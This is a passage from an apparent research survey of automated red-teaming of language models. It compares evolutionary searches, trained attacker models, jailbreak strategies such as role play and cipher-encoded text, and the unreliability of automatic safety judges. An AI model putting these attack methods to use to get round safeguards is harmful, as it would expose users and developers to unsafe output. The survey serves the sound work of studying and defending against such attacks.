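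The practical saving is therefore one scoring call in place of four judge calls. In exchange, the search gives up the advantages for which Samvelyan and colleagues chose comparisons, namely better agreement with people and no maximum score. The measured running times are mixed, partly because RainbowPlus processes so many more candidates:

| Target | Rainbow Teaming (hours) | RainbowPlus (hours) |
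|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.8 | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.8 | 4.8 |
| Ministral 8B | 2.5 | 6.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.2 | 8.4 |

On Ministral 8B, RainbowPlus collected an average of 10,418 prompts, while Rainbow Teaming had 100, one for each cell. The abstract reports these counts alongside success rates of 95.55% for RainbowPlus and 54.36% for Rainbow Teaming, but the 95.55% is for a reduced version of RainbowPlus that keeps only the highest-scoring prompt in each cell. The full collection's success rate in the same test was 87%. It still contains many more working attacks than Rainbow Teaming's 100 prompts, which makes it far more useful as training data.

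However, the comparison doesn't show that the new archive is the better design, because RainbowPlus could try 20 times as many prompts. Both methods ran for 1,000 iterations, but RainbowPlus could try 20 candidates in each, while the baseline tried one. The baseline's 1,000 prompts came to about ten per cell.

In a short test on Llama 2-chat 7B, raising the entry threshold from 0.2 to 0.8 increased the success rate from 66% to 94%. But the number of stored prompts fell from 210 to 102, so the number of successful ones fell from about 139 to about 96.

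*RainbowPlus* also reports results on HarmBench, a benchmark of 400 specific harmful requests. Its average success rate over 12 models was 81.1%, compared with 77.2% for AutoDAN-Turbo, an attacker that builds its own library of strategies. A run took 1.45 hours, compared with 13.5 for AutoDAN-Turbo. Nearly all of the lead in success rate comes from one target, Llama 2 7B Chat, where RainbowPlus scored 79.0% and AutoDAN-Turbo 36.3%. Over the other 11 models the average lead is 0.3 points, and on GPT-4.1 Nano RainbowPlus scored only 6.0%, compared with 20.5% for AutoDAN-Turbo. The AutoDAN-Turbo figures for the ten open models come from earlier publications.

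### Why the same baseline scores 92% in one paper and 54% in another

Rainbow Teaming is the baseline in all these papers, and its success rate varies enormously:

| Who ran it | Target | Mutator | Evaluator | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samvelyan and colleagues | Llama 2-chat 7B | Llama 2 70B | GPT-4 | 92% |
| Toh and colleagues | Llama 2-chat 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama Guard 2, category must match | 54% |
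| Pala and colleagues | Llama 2-chat 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama Guard 2, category must match | 49% |
| Pala and colleagues | Llama 2-chat 7B | Mistral 7B | GPT-4 | 92% |
| *RainbowPlus* | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama Guard 3 | 36% to 47% |
| *RainbowPlus* | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama Guard 3 | 3% to 14% |

Toh and colleagues say they couldn't reproduce the original results, mainly because their mutator was a tenth the size of the in-house model that Samvelyan and colleagues used. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the same small mutator reached 92% when GPT-4 did the rating. It could evidently get unsafe responses, but many of them were in the wrong category.

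A larger mutator may well stay closer to the requested category, which would make Toh and colleagues partly right. The original paper's 92% figure can't show whether it does, because it includes unsafe responses of any kind.

The low rates in *RainbowPlus* need a different explanation, because its evaluator accepts any unsafe response. The mutator was smaller still, the search tried few candidates, and the targets were newer. The baseline may also have had a bug, since the pseudocode for Rainbow Teaming in *RainbowPlus* repeats the missing minus sign from the original paper. If the code has the same error, the baseline favoured cells that already held successful prompts and neglected the rest. This would hurt the baseline most on a target such as Gemma 2, where few cells hold successful prompts to begin with.

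All this makes it impossible to rank methods by success rates from different papers. Even with the same target, the rate depends on the evaluator, the mutator and the number of candidates. It also depends on what the researchers count. Ferret's 95% is a share of cells, each represented by its best prompt, while the 81.1% for RainbowPlus on HarmBench is a share of requests, each of which counts as a success if any of its ten or so rewritten versions works. If each version worked 15% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten works would be

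1 − 0.85^10 ≈ 0.80.

A score of about 80% on this measure could therefore come from prompts that usually fail. And if the rewriting changes the risk category, as in the main version of RainbowPlus, a rewritten prompt that works may no longer be a request for what the benchmark specified.

### Evolving strategies instead of wording

When a language model rewrites the text, it can be hard to tell why a successful prompt worked. Mitra (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, applied MAP-Elites to descriptions of attacks rather than to the text itself. Each description specifies one or two strategies (such as role play), a persona, and an encoding that disguises the text (such as a simple letter cipher). A program uses templates to turn the description into a prompt. The search creates new descriptions by changing one part of an existing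 description or combining parts from two. The grid has six strategies, six encodings and six length intervals.

The result is a profile of each target:

| Target | Strategies that worked | Best fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small-2, a coding model without dedicated safety training | all six | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | hypothetical, multi-turn | 0.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | direct request, multi-turn | 0.8 |
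| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | none | 0.4 |

On GPT-4o-mini and Gemini, the best attacks combined one of these strategies with disguised text. Claude gave ambiguous responses to every strategy, which score 0.4 under the scoring rule. Because every attack scored the same, the search had no basis for choosing among them. Mitra adds that a longer search might still have found a higher-scoring attack.

A profile like this is easier for a developer to act on than a list of prompts, but this one is weak evidence about harm. The fitness function checks for refusal phrases, and every prompt contained the same placeholder, a request for help with an unspecified harmful task. A target can comply with that request without revealing anything dangerous. Mitra also checked 50 responses by hand and estimated that about 12% of the classifications were wrong.

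It is also unclear whether this problem needs an evolutionary search. There are only 36 ways to pair a strategy with an encoding, and a run of 30 generations with 30 attacks each tests up to 900 prompts, enough to try every pair 25 times. Mouret and Clune's remark about going through the cells one by one applies almost literally. Mitra didn't compare the method with such a sweep or with Rainbow Teaming.

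### Groups that form during the search

A grid can only preserve the kinds of variety that somebody listed in advance. Speciation, an older idea from evolutionary computation, instead groups solutions by similarity during the search. It chooses parents within or across these groups, called species, so that one successful family of prompts doesn't take over.

Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation*, build each species around its fittest prompt, the leader. A new prompt joins a species if it is close enough to the leader. The distance between two prompts is a weighted sum of the difference between their embeddings (70%) and the difference between a moderation tool's scores for the responses (30%). Prompts that are not close enough to any leader go into a reserve, where they can start new species. A species that stops improving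 no longer supplies parents.

Over five runs against Llama 3.1 8B, the highest toxicity score was about 0.73 with species and 0.47 without. The gain was confined to the extremes, as the 95th percentile was 0.30 with species and 0.31 without. The researchers didn't test a grid-based method such as MAP-Elites as a baseline.

Their follow-up study, *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026), tested how much the result depends on the definition of a species. It compared the leader rule with a density rule, which puts two prompts in the same species if a chain of similar prompts connects them. Such a chain can connect prompts that are very different from each other. A question about Africa's highest mountain resembles one about its highest lake, which resembles one about the fish in that lake, so the density rule can put questions about mountains and fish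 in the same species.

They combined each rule with two measures of similarity. One was the distance between embeddings. The other used a model trained to judge whether one text implies another, and it treated two prompts as similar if each seemed to imply the other. With ten runs of 2,000 evaluations per combination, the medians were:

| Similarity | Grouping rule | Mean fitness of the 50 best prompts | Number of species |
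|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | leader | 0.69 | 89 |
| Embeddings | density | 0.80 | 55 |
| Implication | leader | 0.63 | 60.5 |
| Implication | density | 0.80 | 2 |
| No species | none | 0.60 | none |

The density rule looks better, but ten runs aren't enough to rank the rules. The 95% interval for its advantage includes zero both with embeddings (−0.113 to 0.215) and with implication (−0.004 to 0.315).

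The last column is more informative. With implication and density, almost the entire grouped population collapsed into one species, though the best prompts were still as fit as in any other version. Many of the best prompts were variations on a few starting prompts. Of the 70 prompts that scored above 0.9 and belonged to no species, 34 came from a single starting prompt. With embeddings and density, 21 species had a best prompt that scored above 0.9, covering 20 different starting topics.

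Speciation removes the need for a list of categories, but someone still has to decide which prompts count as similar. A poor choice can undo the diversity without lowering the scores. In all the versions, the 50 best prompts became more alike as the search went on. Shelar and Desell conclude that the number of species does not measure diversity.

### Training a model to write attacks

A search produces a collection of prompts, whereas a trained attacker model can write new ones on demand. But training an attacker with reinforcement learning can make it converge on a few attacks, as Perez and colleagues found. Researchers have tried several ways to prevent this.

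#### Separate goals and a reward for difference

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming*, first have a language model produce a long list of goals, then train an attacker to achieve whichever goal it is given. Each goal comes with its own yes-or-no question for a grading model. In one harmless example, the goal is to make an assistant urge the user to exercise every day, and the question is whether the response does so. The reward is the probability that the grader assigns to "yes". For goals that involve unsafe content, the reward is the average of this probability and a general moderation score.

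This prevents the attacker from using one request for every goal, since an answer about exercise earns no reward when the goal was something else, but the attacker can still use the same trick each time. Beutel and colleagues noticed that their attacker had learned only a few tactics, even though it scored well on the usual diversity measures. They let it make several attempts in a row, showed it the earlier ones, and rewarded each attempt for succeeding and for differing in style from those before it. They report that the attacks were highly effective and considerably more diverse than those of earlier general methods.

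This approach needs less manual work than a grid because a model can write the goals, but it brings back the problem of how to weigh novelty against success.

#### Sampling in proportion to reward

Lee and colleagues trained their attackers as generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which learn to produce each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. Let w(x) be the reward of prompt x, as a positive number, and π(x) the probability that the attacker writes it. A common way to train such a model is to minimize

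(log Z + log π(x) − log w(x))²,

where Z is a number that the model learns along the way. If this is zero for every prompt, then π(x) = w(x)/Z, which is the desired proportion.

Suppose two prompts have rewards of 3 and 2, but the attacker writes the first one 99 times as often. Ordinary reinforcement learning would not correct this imbalance, because the first prompt has the higher reward. This method lowers the first prompt's probability and raises the second's, because the first is far too likely for its reward.

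The drawback of strict proportionality is that weak prompts also get a share of the probability, and they vastly outnumber strong ones. The usual remedy is to make the reward much steeper by setting w(x) = π_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β). Yun and colleagues give the same formula for the optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, so the two approaches have the same ideal attacker, at least when their constants match. They differ in how they train toward it.

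GFlowNets can also learn from prompts that the attacker no longer writes. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which about half of the training steps use stored prompts. A new prompt is stored only if its wording and embedding differ enough from those of the prompts already there. None of this guarantees success. In a paper about GFlowNets, Kwon and colleagues warn that methods trained for variety can still collapse.

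#### A grid inside the training

Wang and colleagues object that two prompts can have distant embeddings and still be the same attack. They keep the GFlowNet but define variety by a grid of 14 risk categories and 11 attack styles, which makes 154 cells. The attacker gets an instruction to write a prompt with category c and style s, and its reward is

r(c, s, x) = E[p(c | x, y) · p(s | x) · r(x, y)].

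Here y is the target's response and r(x, y) is the probability, according to Llama Guard 3, that the response is unsafe. The other two factors are the probabilities that the exchange belongs to the requested category and that the prompt has the requested style. If the unsafe probability and the category probability are both 0.9, a prompt in the right style (0.9) gets a reward of 0.73, while one in the wrong style (0.1) gets 0.08. Repeating the same attack under a different label therefore gets little reward, whereas it would work in Rainbow Teaming, which doesn't check the label.

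The method trains four attackers and divides the styles among them. Every 400 steps it reassigns them, giving each attacker the styles it already writes in most often. The store of earlier prompts is itself an archive, with separate space for each cell, so a moderately successful prompt in a rare style doesn't have to compete with the best prompts overall.

The main approaches differ in what they optimise as follows:

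| Approach | What it optimises | What preserves variety |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | the most unsafe response in each cell | competition only within a cell |
| RainbowPlus | the number of prompts above a threshold | equal attention to all cells |
| REINFORCE | average success, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model | only the penalty |
| Goals with diversity rewards | success at a given goal, and difference from earlier attempts | the list of goals and the reward for new styles |
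| GFlowNet | a match between each prompt's probability and its reward | lower probability for overused prompts |
| Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming | success in a requested category and style | the grid, in both the reward and the store |

### Head-to-head results

Wang and colleagues also ran the broadest direct comparison. They sorted the prompts from each method into the 154 cells with the same classifiers and kept the one with the highest unsafe score in each. The table gives the QD-score (the sum of these scores, so at most 154) and, in brackets, the coverage:

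| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 32.1 (40%) | 53.2 (66%) | 60.0 (46%) |
| Ruby Teaming | 45.5 (58%) | 74.8 (82%) | 64.6 (54%) |
| REINFORCE | 64.2 (58%) | 63.9 (58%) | 81.2 (68%) |
| GFlowNet | 80.2 (74%) | 77.0 (75%) | 101.3 (80%) |
| Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming | 102.2 (96%) | 93.9 (98%) | 130.2 (98%) |

Ruby Teaming beat Rainbow Teaming on all three targets, which supports the original claim with a different team, set of targets and evaluator. The difference on Qwen is small compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 32.4 for Ruby Teaming.

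Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming clearly comes first, but high coverage is expected because it is the only trained attacker in the table that learned from this grid. Dividing the QD-score by the number of filled cells gives the average score per filled cell. On Llama 3.1, this is about 0.69 for Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming, 0.70 for the GFlowNet and 0.72 for REINFORCE. On Gemma 2, Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming has the lowest average of the three, at 0.62. Its advantage on these two targets comes entirely from filling more cells, while on Qwen2.5 it also finds stronger attacks.

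The same classifiers supplied the rewards and scored the results. To test whether this affected the comparison, Wang and colleagues had a different model relabel the attack styles. The QD-scores of all three trained methods fell somewhat, but their order stayed the same. This is good evidence that the lead doesn't depend on the quirks of one style classifier, although the test reused the original categories and unsafe scores.

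The comparison between trained attackers and searches is much less fair. Rainbow Teaming and Ruby Teaming started from existing collections of harmful requests. The trained attackers started from a model that the researchers had fine-tuned on a better set of attacks, made with PAIR. On Llama 3.1, this model scored 52.2 before any reinforcement learning, compared with Rainbow Teaming's final score of 32.1. The table therefore can't show whether training beats searching when both have the same starting material.

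Wang and colleagues suggest using the prompts from Rainbow Teaming or Ruby Teaming as starting data for a trained attacker. This would combine the search's ability to explore with the attacker's ability to write new prompts on request, but they did not test it.

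## How far the success rates, labels and diversity scores can be trusted

In all these experiments, models decide which responses are unsafe, and sometimes which category a prompt belongs to. Researchers have compared some of these decisions with those of people and other models. The comparisons leave little doubt that the searches find real failures, but they give less support to the exact percentages and to the idea that a full grid contains many different failures.

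### How often judges agree with people

Samvelyan and colleagues tested their evaluators by having four of their team label 100 responses from their archives as safe or unsafe. The four followed Llama Guard's list of harms and didn't know what success rate to expect. On average they called 70% of the responses unsafe, compared with 66% for GPT-4 and 77% for Llama Guard. These rates are lower than the 92% in the main experiment mainly because some of the archives came from targets with a protective system prompt.

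Two evaluators who both say "unsafe" most of the time will often agree by luck. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two people who each call 70% of responses unsafe would agree by chance on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of them. The people in this test agreed on 83%, so kappa is about (0.83 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.60. The same calculation for the other pairs gives:

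| Evaluators | Agreement | Kappa (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 83% | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 and a person | 81% | 0.56 |
| Llama Guard and a person | 78% | 0.44 |
| GPT-4 and Llama Guard | 79% | 0.49 |

GPT-4 agreed with the human annotators almost as often as they agreed with each other, and its ratings gave a slightly lower overall success rate than theirs. This is good evidence that GPT-4 did not inflate the original results, although the sample is small and the annotators were rating their own method. But the annotators disagreed with each other on about one response in six, so a difference of a few percentage points between two archives' success rates means little, whether people or GPT-4 rate the responses.

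Newer judges seem to do better. *RedDarwin* (2026), which describes a method for evolving attacks on recent models, reports that two people agreed with its judge on 95 and 96 of 100 responses. *SIRAJ* (2025) reports 94% agreement on 100 tests of AI agents.

Human rating is slow, the results vary with the raters' fatigue and expertise, and panellists often disagree about what counts as a success, according to *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025). A single run of Rainbow Teaming produces 32,000 or more candidates, far too many to rate by hand, so researchers have to use an automatic judge and check a sample of its decisions.

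### Where the disagreements fall

High agreement can hide errors, because most responses are easy to classify. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared eight evaluators on the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models. The models were attacked with GCG, which adds a string of optimised characters to a harmful request. One of the researchers labelled every response by hand and found 48 successful attacks.

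All eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses (89%), and they called 918 of those unsuccessful. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 successes, the cases that determine the success rate. The evaluators' agreement with the human labels, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.21 to 0.81.

The choice of evaluator could even change which model looked safer:

| Evaluator | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
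|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench's classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% |

HarmBench's classifier missed many of Llama 3's responses to requests for fake news and fake reviews. The moderation tool flagged refusals, mostly because they mentioned bombs or other weapons. The two models scored within a point of each other on the other six evaluators.

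However, all eight evaluators rated GCG far below a second attack, which removes the internal signal behind a model's refusals. The gap ranged from 58 to 91 points, depending on the evaluator. Automatic judges can therefore identify a much stronger attack, but they are unreliable when attacks differ by only a few points.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as harm. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. One person assigned the labels in Wan and colleagues' own study, so those labels are a reference point and may be wrong.

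### What happens when a search selects for the judge's mistakes

A judge that makes few mistakes on ordinary responses can make many on the contents of an archive. In the test by Wan and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 flagged 20 of the 992 responses that the human labels counted as unsuccessful, an error rate of 2%. Suppose a target never gives an unsafe response, and a search makes 100 attempts per cell and keeps anything that this classifier flags. If the errors are independent, the share of cells with a supposed success will be

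1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87.

Real targets do fail, and a real judge's errors are not independent. But the example shows why a low judge error rate is not enough when the search can try many prompts and keep the ones the judge gets wrong.

For the cybersecurity archive, people checked the result. Samvelyan and colleagues searched a ten-by-ten grid for prompts that would get a target model to write insecure code or help with a cyberattack. Llama 2-chat 70B analysed each response, and CodeLlama 34B Instruct then decided whether it was malicious. The same procedure guided the search and scored the final archives.

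| Target | Automatic success rate | Success rate by human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-chat 7B | 100% | 94% |
| Llama 2-chat 70B | 100% | 80% |
| CodeLlama 7B Instruct | 100% | 92% |
| CodeLlama 34B Instruct | 100% | 80% |

The attacks clearly worked, but the automatic score overstated their success by 6 to 20 points and hid a difference between small and large targets. The score was least accurate for the two targets that also served as judges. This could be a coincidence, since the experts examined only one archive per target.

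In the safety domain, the version of Rainbow Teaming that selected prompts by their Llama Guard score did better than the usual version when evaluated with Llama Guard, but worse when evaluated with GPT-4. Samvelyan and colleagues also found that its prompts were lower in quality. As they expected, the search made few further changes once the scores neared their maximum.

Pala and colleagues found the same pattern with exact figures. They tried four ways of choosing among the candidates in Ferret. Each cell of the table gives the success rate by Llama Guard 2, then by GPT-4:

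| How the search chooses | Llama 2-chat 7B | Llama 3-Instruct 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 score | 100% / 78% | 100% / 76% |
| Comparisons by Mistral 7B | 97% / 75% | 99% / 89% |
| Comparisons, then Llama Guard 2 score | 94% / 91% | 95% / 80% |
| Reward model | 95% / 95% | 94% / 89% |

Llama Guard 2 rated every prompt it selected a success, but GPT-4 rated about a quarter of them failures. The gaps between judges are smallest with the reward model, which is a better reason to use it than its success rate.

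Selection by score can't fully explain the gaps, because the version that used only Mistral's comparisons also has a 22-point gap on Llama 2. All four versions use the Llama Guard 2 category filter, so its mistakes affect all of them. The Llama Guard 2 figures are also the highest from any point in the run, and the GPT-4 figures come from that same point. This choice raises Llama Guard 2's figures relative to GPT-4's even if neither evaluator is biased.

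Different definitions of unsafe content also explain part of the gap. Llama Guard 2 counts specialised financial, medical or legal advice as a violation. GPT-4 labelled only 30% of the responses in this category unsafe when the prompts for Llama 2 were selected by score. Excluding the category raises the overall share that GPT-4 labelled unsafe from 78% to 83%, so the category accounts for about five of the 22 points.

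A response to a fairly ordinary question can count as harmful in this way. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts, one of which asks for tips on using adult dating apps. The set includes ten prompts about political activities, and they considered that answering only one of these would clearly violate OpenAI's policy.

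#### The strongest evidence against judges

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes an audit with 6,642 human labels for responses that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. The audit covered four target models and five kinds of attack. People agreed with the judge in only 1,437 cases, or 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless, but the counts and the distribution of scores both point to 22%.) On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other judges were right only slightly more than half the time.

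Judges may still do better than chance on ordinary responses, because the audit excluded everything the first judge had labelled safe, including all the obvious refusals it recognised. That left only hard cases, but they resemble the responses a search keeps. The audit also gives reason for caution about any method that makes many attempts. Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of a request, had the highest success rate against one small target before the researchers corrected for the judge's false alarms, and the lowest afterwards.

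Using several judges doesn't solve the problem, because for some kinds of request the judges in the audit agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. If each flagged response has a 22% chance of being harmful, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten is harmful is 1 − 0.78^10 ≈ 92%. RainbowPlus can offer this protection because it keeps many prompts per cell, unlike archives that store only one.

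The audit should not replace the human check of Rainbow Teaming, in which people examined actual archives and found slightly more unsafe responses than GPT-4 did. Selection does not always inflate results much. Chouldechova and colleagues studied an attack that samples many responses and submits the best one to a judge. Choosing the response with a separate classifier instead of the judge lowered the success rate only modestly. However, the classifier and the judge had similar training, so they may share some mistakes.

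#### Errors that differ between models

Even without any selection, a judge can make equally safe models look different. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR the share of failed attacks that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α).

Suppose half of the attacks succeed against each of two models, and the judge is 80% accurate on each model. On the first model, the judge correctly identifies 76% of the successful attacks and wrongly labels 16% of the failed ones as successes. On the second, those figures are 90% and 30%. The measured success rates are therefore 46% and 60%, although the true rate is 50% for both models.

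A judge's mistakes can also make a model look safer than it is. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of responses raised the share of harmful ones that a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. If the target replies in the style of the prompt, a grid cell for an attack style such as slang or an uncommon dialect may appear resistant because the judge misses harmful replies in that style.

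### Prompts in the wrong category

Rainbow Teaming doesn't check its labels. When Pala and colleagues reran it on Llama 2-chat 7B, the success rate was 92% when GPT-4 judged the responses but 49% when Llama Guard 2 did, because the Llama Guard 2 measure also requires the right category. In a grid of 110 cells, that is about 101 unsafe responses, of which about 54 match the category they are filed under.

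The errors fall very unevenly:

| Risk category | Unsafe, by GPT-4 | Violates this category, by Llama Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crimes | 100% | 100% |
| Violent crimes | 90% | 0% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 100% | 0% |
| Privacy | 90% | 20% |

A developer who read this archive as a map would conclude that the target helps with violent crime in almost every attack style. According to Llama Guard 2's labels, the archive contains no examples of this. Similarly, if all the history cells in a trivia archive held geography questions, coverage would be 100%, but the developer would learn nothing about how well the model knows history. A wrongly filled cell is in some ways worse than an empty one, because an empty cell at least shows where to keep looking.

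The original experiment probably had a much smaller problem. Samvelyan and colleagues also used Llama Guard to count a response as a success only if it violated the assigned category, and the success rate on the same target was still 95%. This supports Toh and colleagues' view that their own, smaller mutator caused the problem. But Llama Guard assessed one category at a time and may sometimes have flagged a response that was harmful in a different way. Nobody checked whether the prompts had the right attack style.

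Pala and colleagues' category filter fixed most of this, raising the success rate measured by Llama Guard 2 to 89%, but it lowered the rate measured by GPT-4 from 92% to 81%. Two thirds of that drop came from specialised advice, which fell from 70% to 20%, and sexual content, which fell from 80% to 50%. Some of the unfiltered prompts in these two categories may have succeeded by asking for something else that GPT-4 rated as worse. If so, the lower rate is more accurate. A third classifier that had no part in the search could test this. The filter also requires extra computing, since the target must answer the rejected candidates before the classifier can sort them.

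Wang and colleagues use classifiers to sort the finished prompts. The resulting labels describe the actual prompt and response, but they are only as accurate as the classifiers. Each prompt also gets only one label, so a prompt that uses both slang and role play counts toward only one of those styles.

### What the diversity scores ignore

Only 11 of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed measured the diversity of attacks at all. Papers on quality-diversity search usually do, with some mixture of these four scores:

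| Score | What it measures | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | filled cells divided by all cells | whether the prompts work, and whether they resemble each other |
| QD-score | the sum of fitness over the filled cells | whether the total comes from a few strong cells or many weak ones |
| Self-BLEU | how many words and short phrases each prompt shares with the rest | meaning and success |
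| Shannon evenness | how evenly the successes are spread over the categories | the number of successes, their wording and their attack style |

None of them detects a prompt in the wrong cell if the archive takes its labels from the mutator's instructions.

Coverage is an especially weak measure of success when a search starts from existing prompts. Pala and colleagues start by filling their archive with harmless prompts, so coverage can be complete before the search has found any attack.

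The QD-score takes success into account but can rank an archive with large gaps above a full one. An archive with 55 cells at a fitness of 0.95 and 45 empty cells has a QD-score of 55 × 0.95 = 52.25, while one with 100 cells at 0.5 scores 50. A third archive, with 50 cells at 1 and 50 at 0, also scores 50, although it is much more useful than 100 borderline cases. The share of cells above a stated fitness would separate all three. The QD-score also grows with the number of cells, so it can only be used to compare methods on the same grid.

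Self-BLEU looks at wording alone. "Who was the first president of Finland?" and "Who was the first president of France?" ask for different facts, but they have a BLEU score of

(7/8 × 5/7 × 4/6 × 3/5)^(1/4) ≈ 0.71.

An attacker could get an excellent self-BLEU by rephrasing one attack. For example, "Which mountain is the second-highest in Africa?" and "What African peak is shorter only than Kilimanjaro?" ask for the same fact but score 0, because they share no sequence of two or more words. Self-BLEU also tends to rise with the number of prompts, since each has more texts to overlap with, so it is unfair to compare an archive of 100 prompts with one of 10,000.

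For Shannon evenness, let S be the number of risk categories, nᵢ the number of successful prompts in category i, and N the total number of successes. Toh and colleagues define the index as

−Σ (nᵢ/N) · ln(nᵢ/N) / ln S.

The diversity index is 1 when every category has the same number of successes, and 0 when one category has them all. Ruby Teaming scored 0.95 and Rainbow Teaming 0.89, although neither method had any success in the category of child sexual exploitation. With one of the 11 categories empty, the highest possible score is ln 10 / ln 11 ≈ 0.96, so Ruby Teaming scored almost as high as it could have. An archive with just one successful prompt in each category would score 1, which is higher than Ruby Teaming scored with 81 successes.

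### How copies can improve the success rate

Samvelyan and colleagues ran their search with and without the filter that rejects near-copies of a parent prompt. They measured diversity in several ways, with three runs for each version:

| | With the filter | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate (GPT-4) | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Self-BLEU | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| BERTScore | 0.74 | 0.83 |
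| Compression ratio | 3.10 | 6.35 |

ROUGE-L measures shared sequences of words, and BERTScore compares texts by their embeddings. The compression ratio measures how much a standard compression program shrinks the archive, and a more repetitive archive shrinks more. In every row except the first, a lower number means more variety.

Without the filter, the search copied effective prompts into many cells. This version looks better on success rate, and the copying can't be detected from its coverage or QD-score. The copies have some diagnostic value because they show that one attack works under many labels, but they also mean that 100 filled cells can contain fewer than 100 distinct attacks.

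BERTScore changed much less than the measures based on wording. The filter may have produced more variety in phrasing than in meaning, or BERTScore may be high for any two harmful requests, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

### A stricter definition of coverage

In Rainbow Teaming, one unsafe response is enough for a cell to count as a success. Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, set a much higher bar. They replace the grid with P safety policies, each describing a kind of harm, and L languages. A policy counts as covered in a language only if the attacker finds more than 1,000 different successful prompts in 10,000 attempts:

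Coverage = (1/PL) · Σ 1[x(p, l) > 1,000].

Here x(p, l) is the number of different successful prompts for policy p in language l, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A new prompt counts as different if its overlap in two-word sequences with each earlier successful prompt is below a third. In the main experiments, a prompt counts as successful only if Llama Guard 3 labels all five of the target's sampled responses unsafe.

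This definition measures how readily a target fails, so a single lucky response has almost no effect, but it misses rare failures. If 900 different attacks worked on a target under one policy, that policy would still count as uncovered, whereas an archive would record the failure after the first attack. The cut-off also hides differences in degree. The 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 both have a coverage of nine policies out of 14, although their average success rates differ slightly.

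Hu and colleagues measure diversity separately, by grouping 1,000 successful prompts per policy into topics and counting the topics. They also measure fidelity, which is how closely the prompts resemble those of real users. For this they fine-tuned a small language model on real user prompts and compared how well it predicts real prompts and attacks. A higher score means that the attacks look more natural. The table shows how different training data for the attacker changed the results against Llama 3.1 8B, in English:

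| Attacker's training | Policies covered (of 14) | Average success | Topics | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| Successful prompts | 13 | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| Successful prompts, similar ones removed | 12 | 52.5% | 346 | 0.436 |
| The same, plus a preference for natural wording | 12 | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

Training on successes alone more than doubled the success rate but slightly reduced the number of topics. Removing similar prompts from the training data then almost doubled the number of topics, but reduced the number of policies by one and the success rate by about four points. A developer who wants varied training data would probably accept that trade, but could not identify it from the success rate alone.

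The stricter definition still depends on Llama Guard 3, which both selects the attacker's training examples and judges the results. Requiring five unsafe responses excludes prompts that only occasionally elicit one from the target, but it does not help if Llama Guard 3 wrongly labels all five responses unsafe.

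## What one round of fine-tuning on an archive achieves

A developer who has an archive of successful prompts can try fine-tuning the model to refuse them. Samvelyan and colleagues tested this on one model. The training stopped almost all the attacks they had collected, but a new search still found successful prompts for more than a third of the grid.

### The experiment

Samvelyan and colleagues ran Rainbow Teaming 15 times against Llama 2-chat 7B, producing 15 archives of 100 prompts each. They used 12 archives (1,200 prompts) for training and kept the other three (300 prompts) for testing. They generated a safe refusal for every training prompt with Llama 2-chat 70B and a handwritten system prompt, then fine-tuned the 7B model on the pairs of prompts and refusals.

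The training was light. Each update used 32 pairs, so one pass through the data takes about 38 updates. The learning rate, which scales how much each update changes the model's weights, was only 2 × 10⁻⁷. Llama 2-chat had already had a lot of safety training, so the new data probably extended its existing refusals to more kinds of phrasing.

The researchers tested the fine-tuned model in two ways. A replay test gives it prompts that the search found before fine-tuning, in this case the 300 held-out ones. A re-attack test runs the whole search again with the fine-tuned model as the target.

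| Test | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Replay, rated by GPT-4 | 92% | 0.3% |
| Replay, rated by Llama Guard | 95% | 0.7% |
| Re-attack, 2,000 iterations | 92% | 39% |

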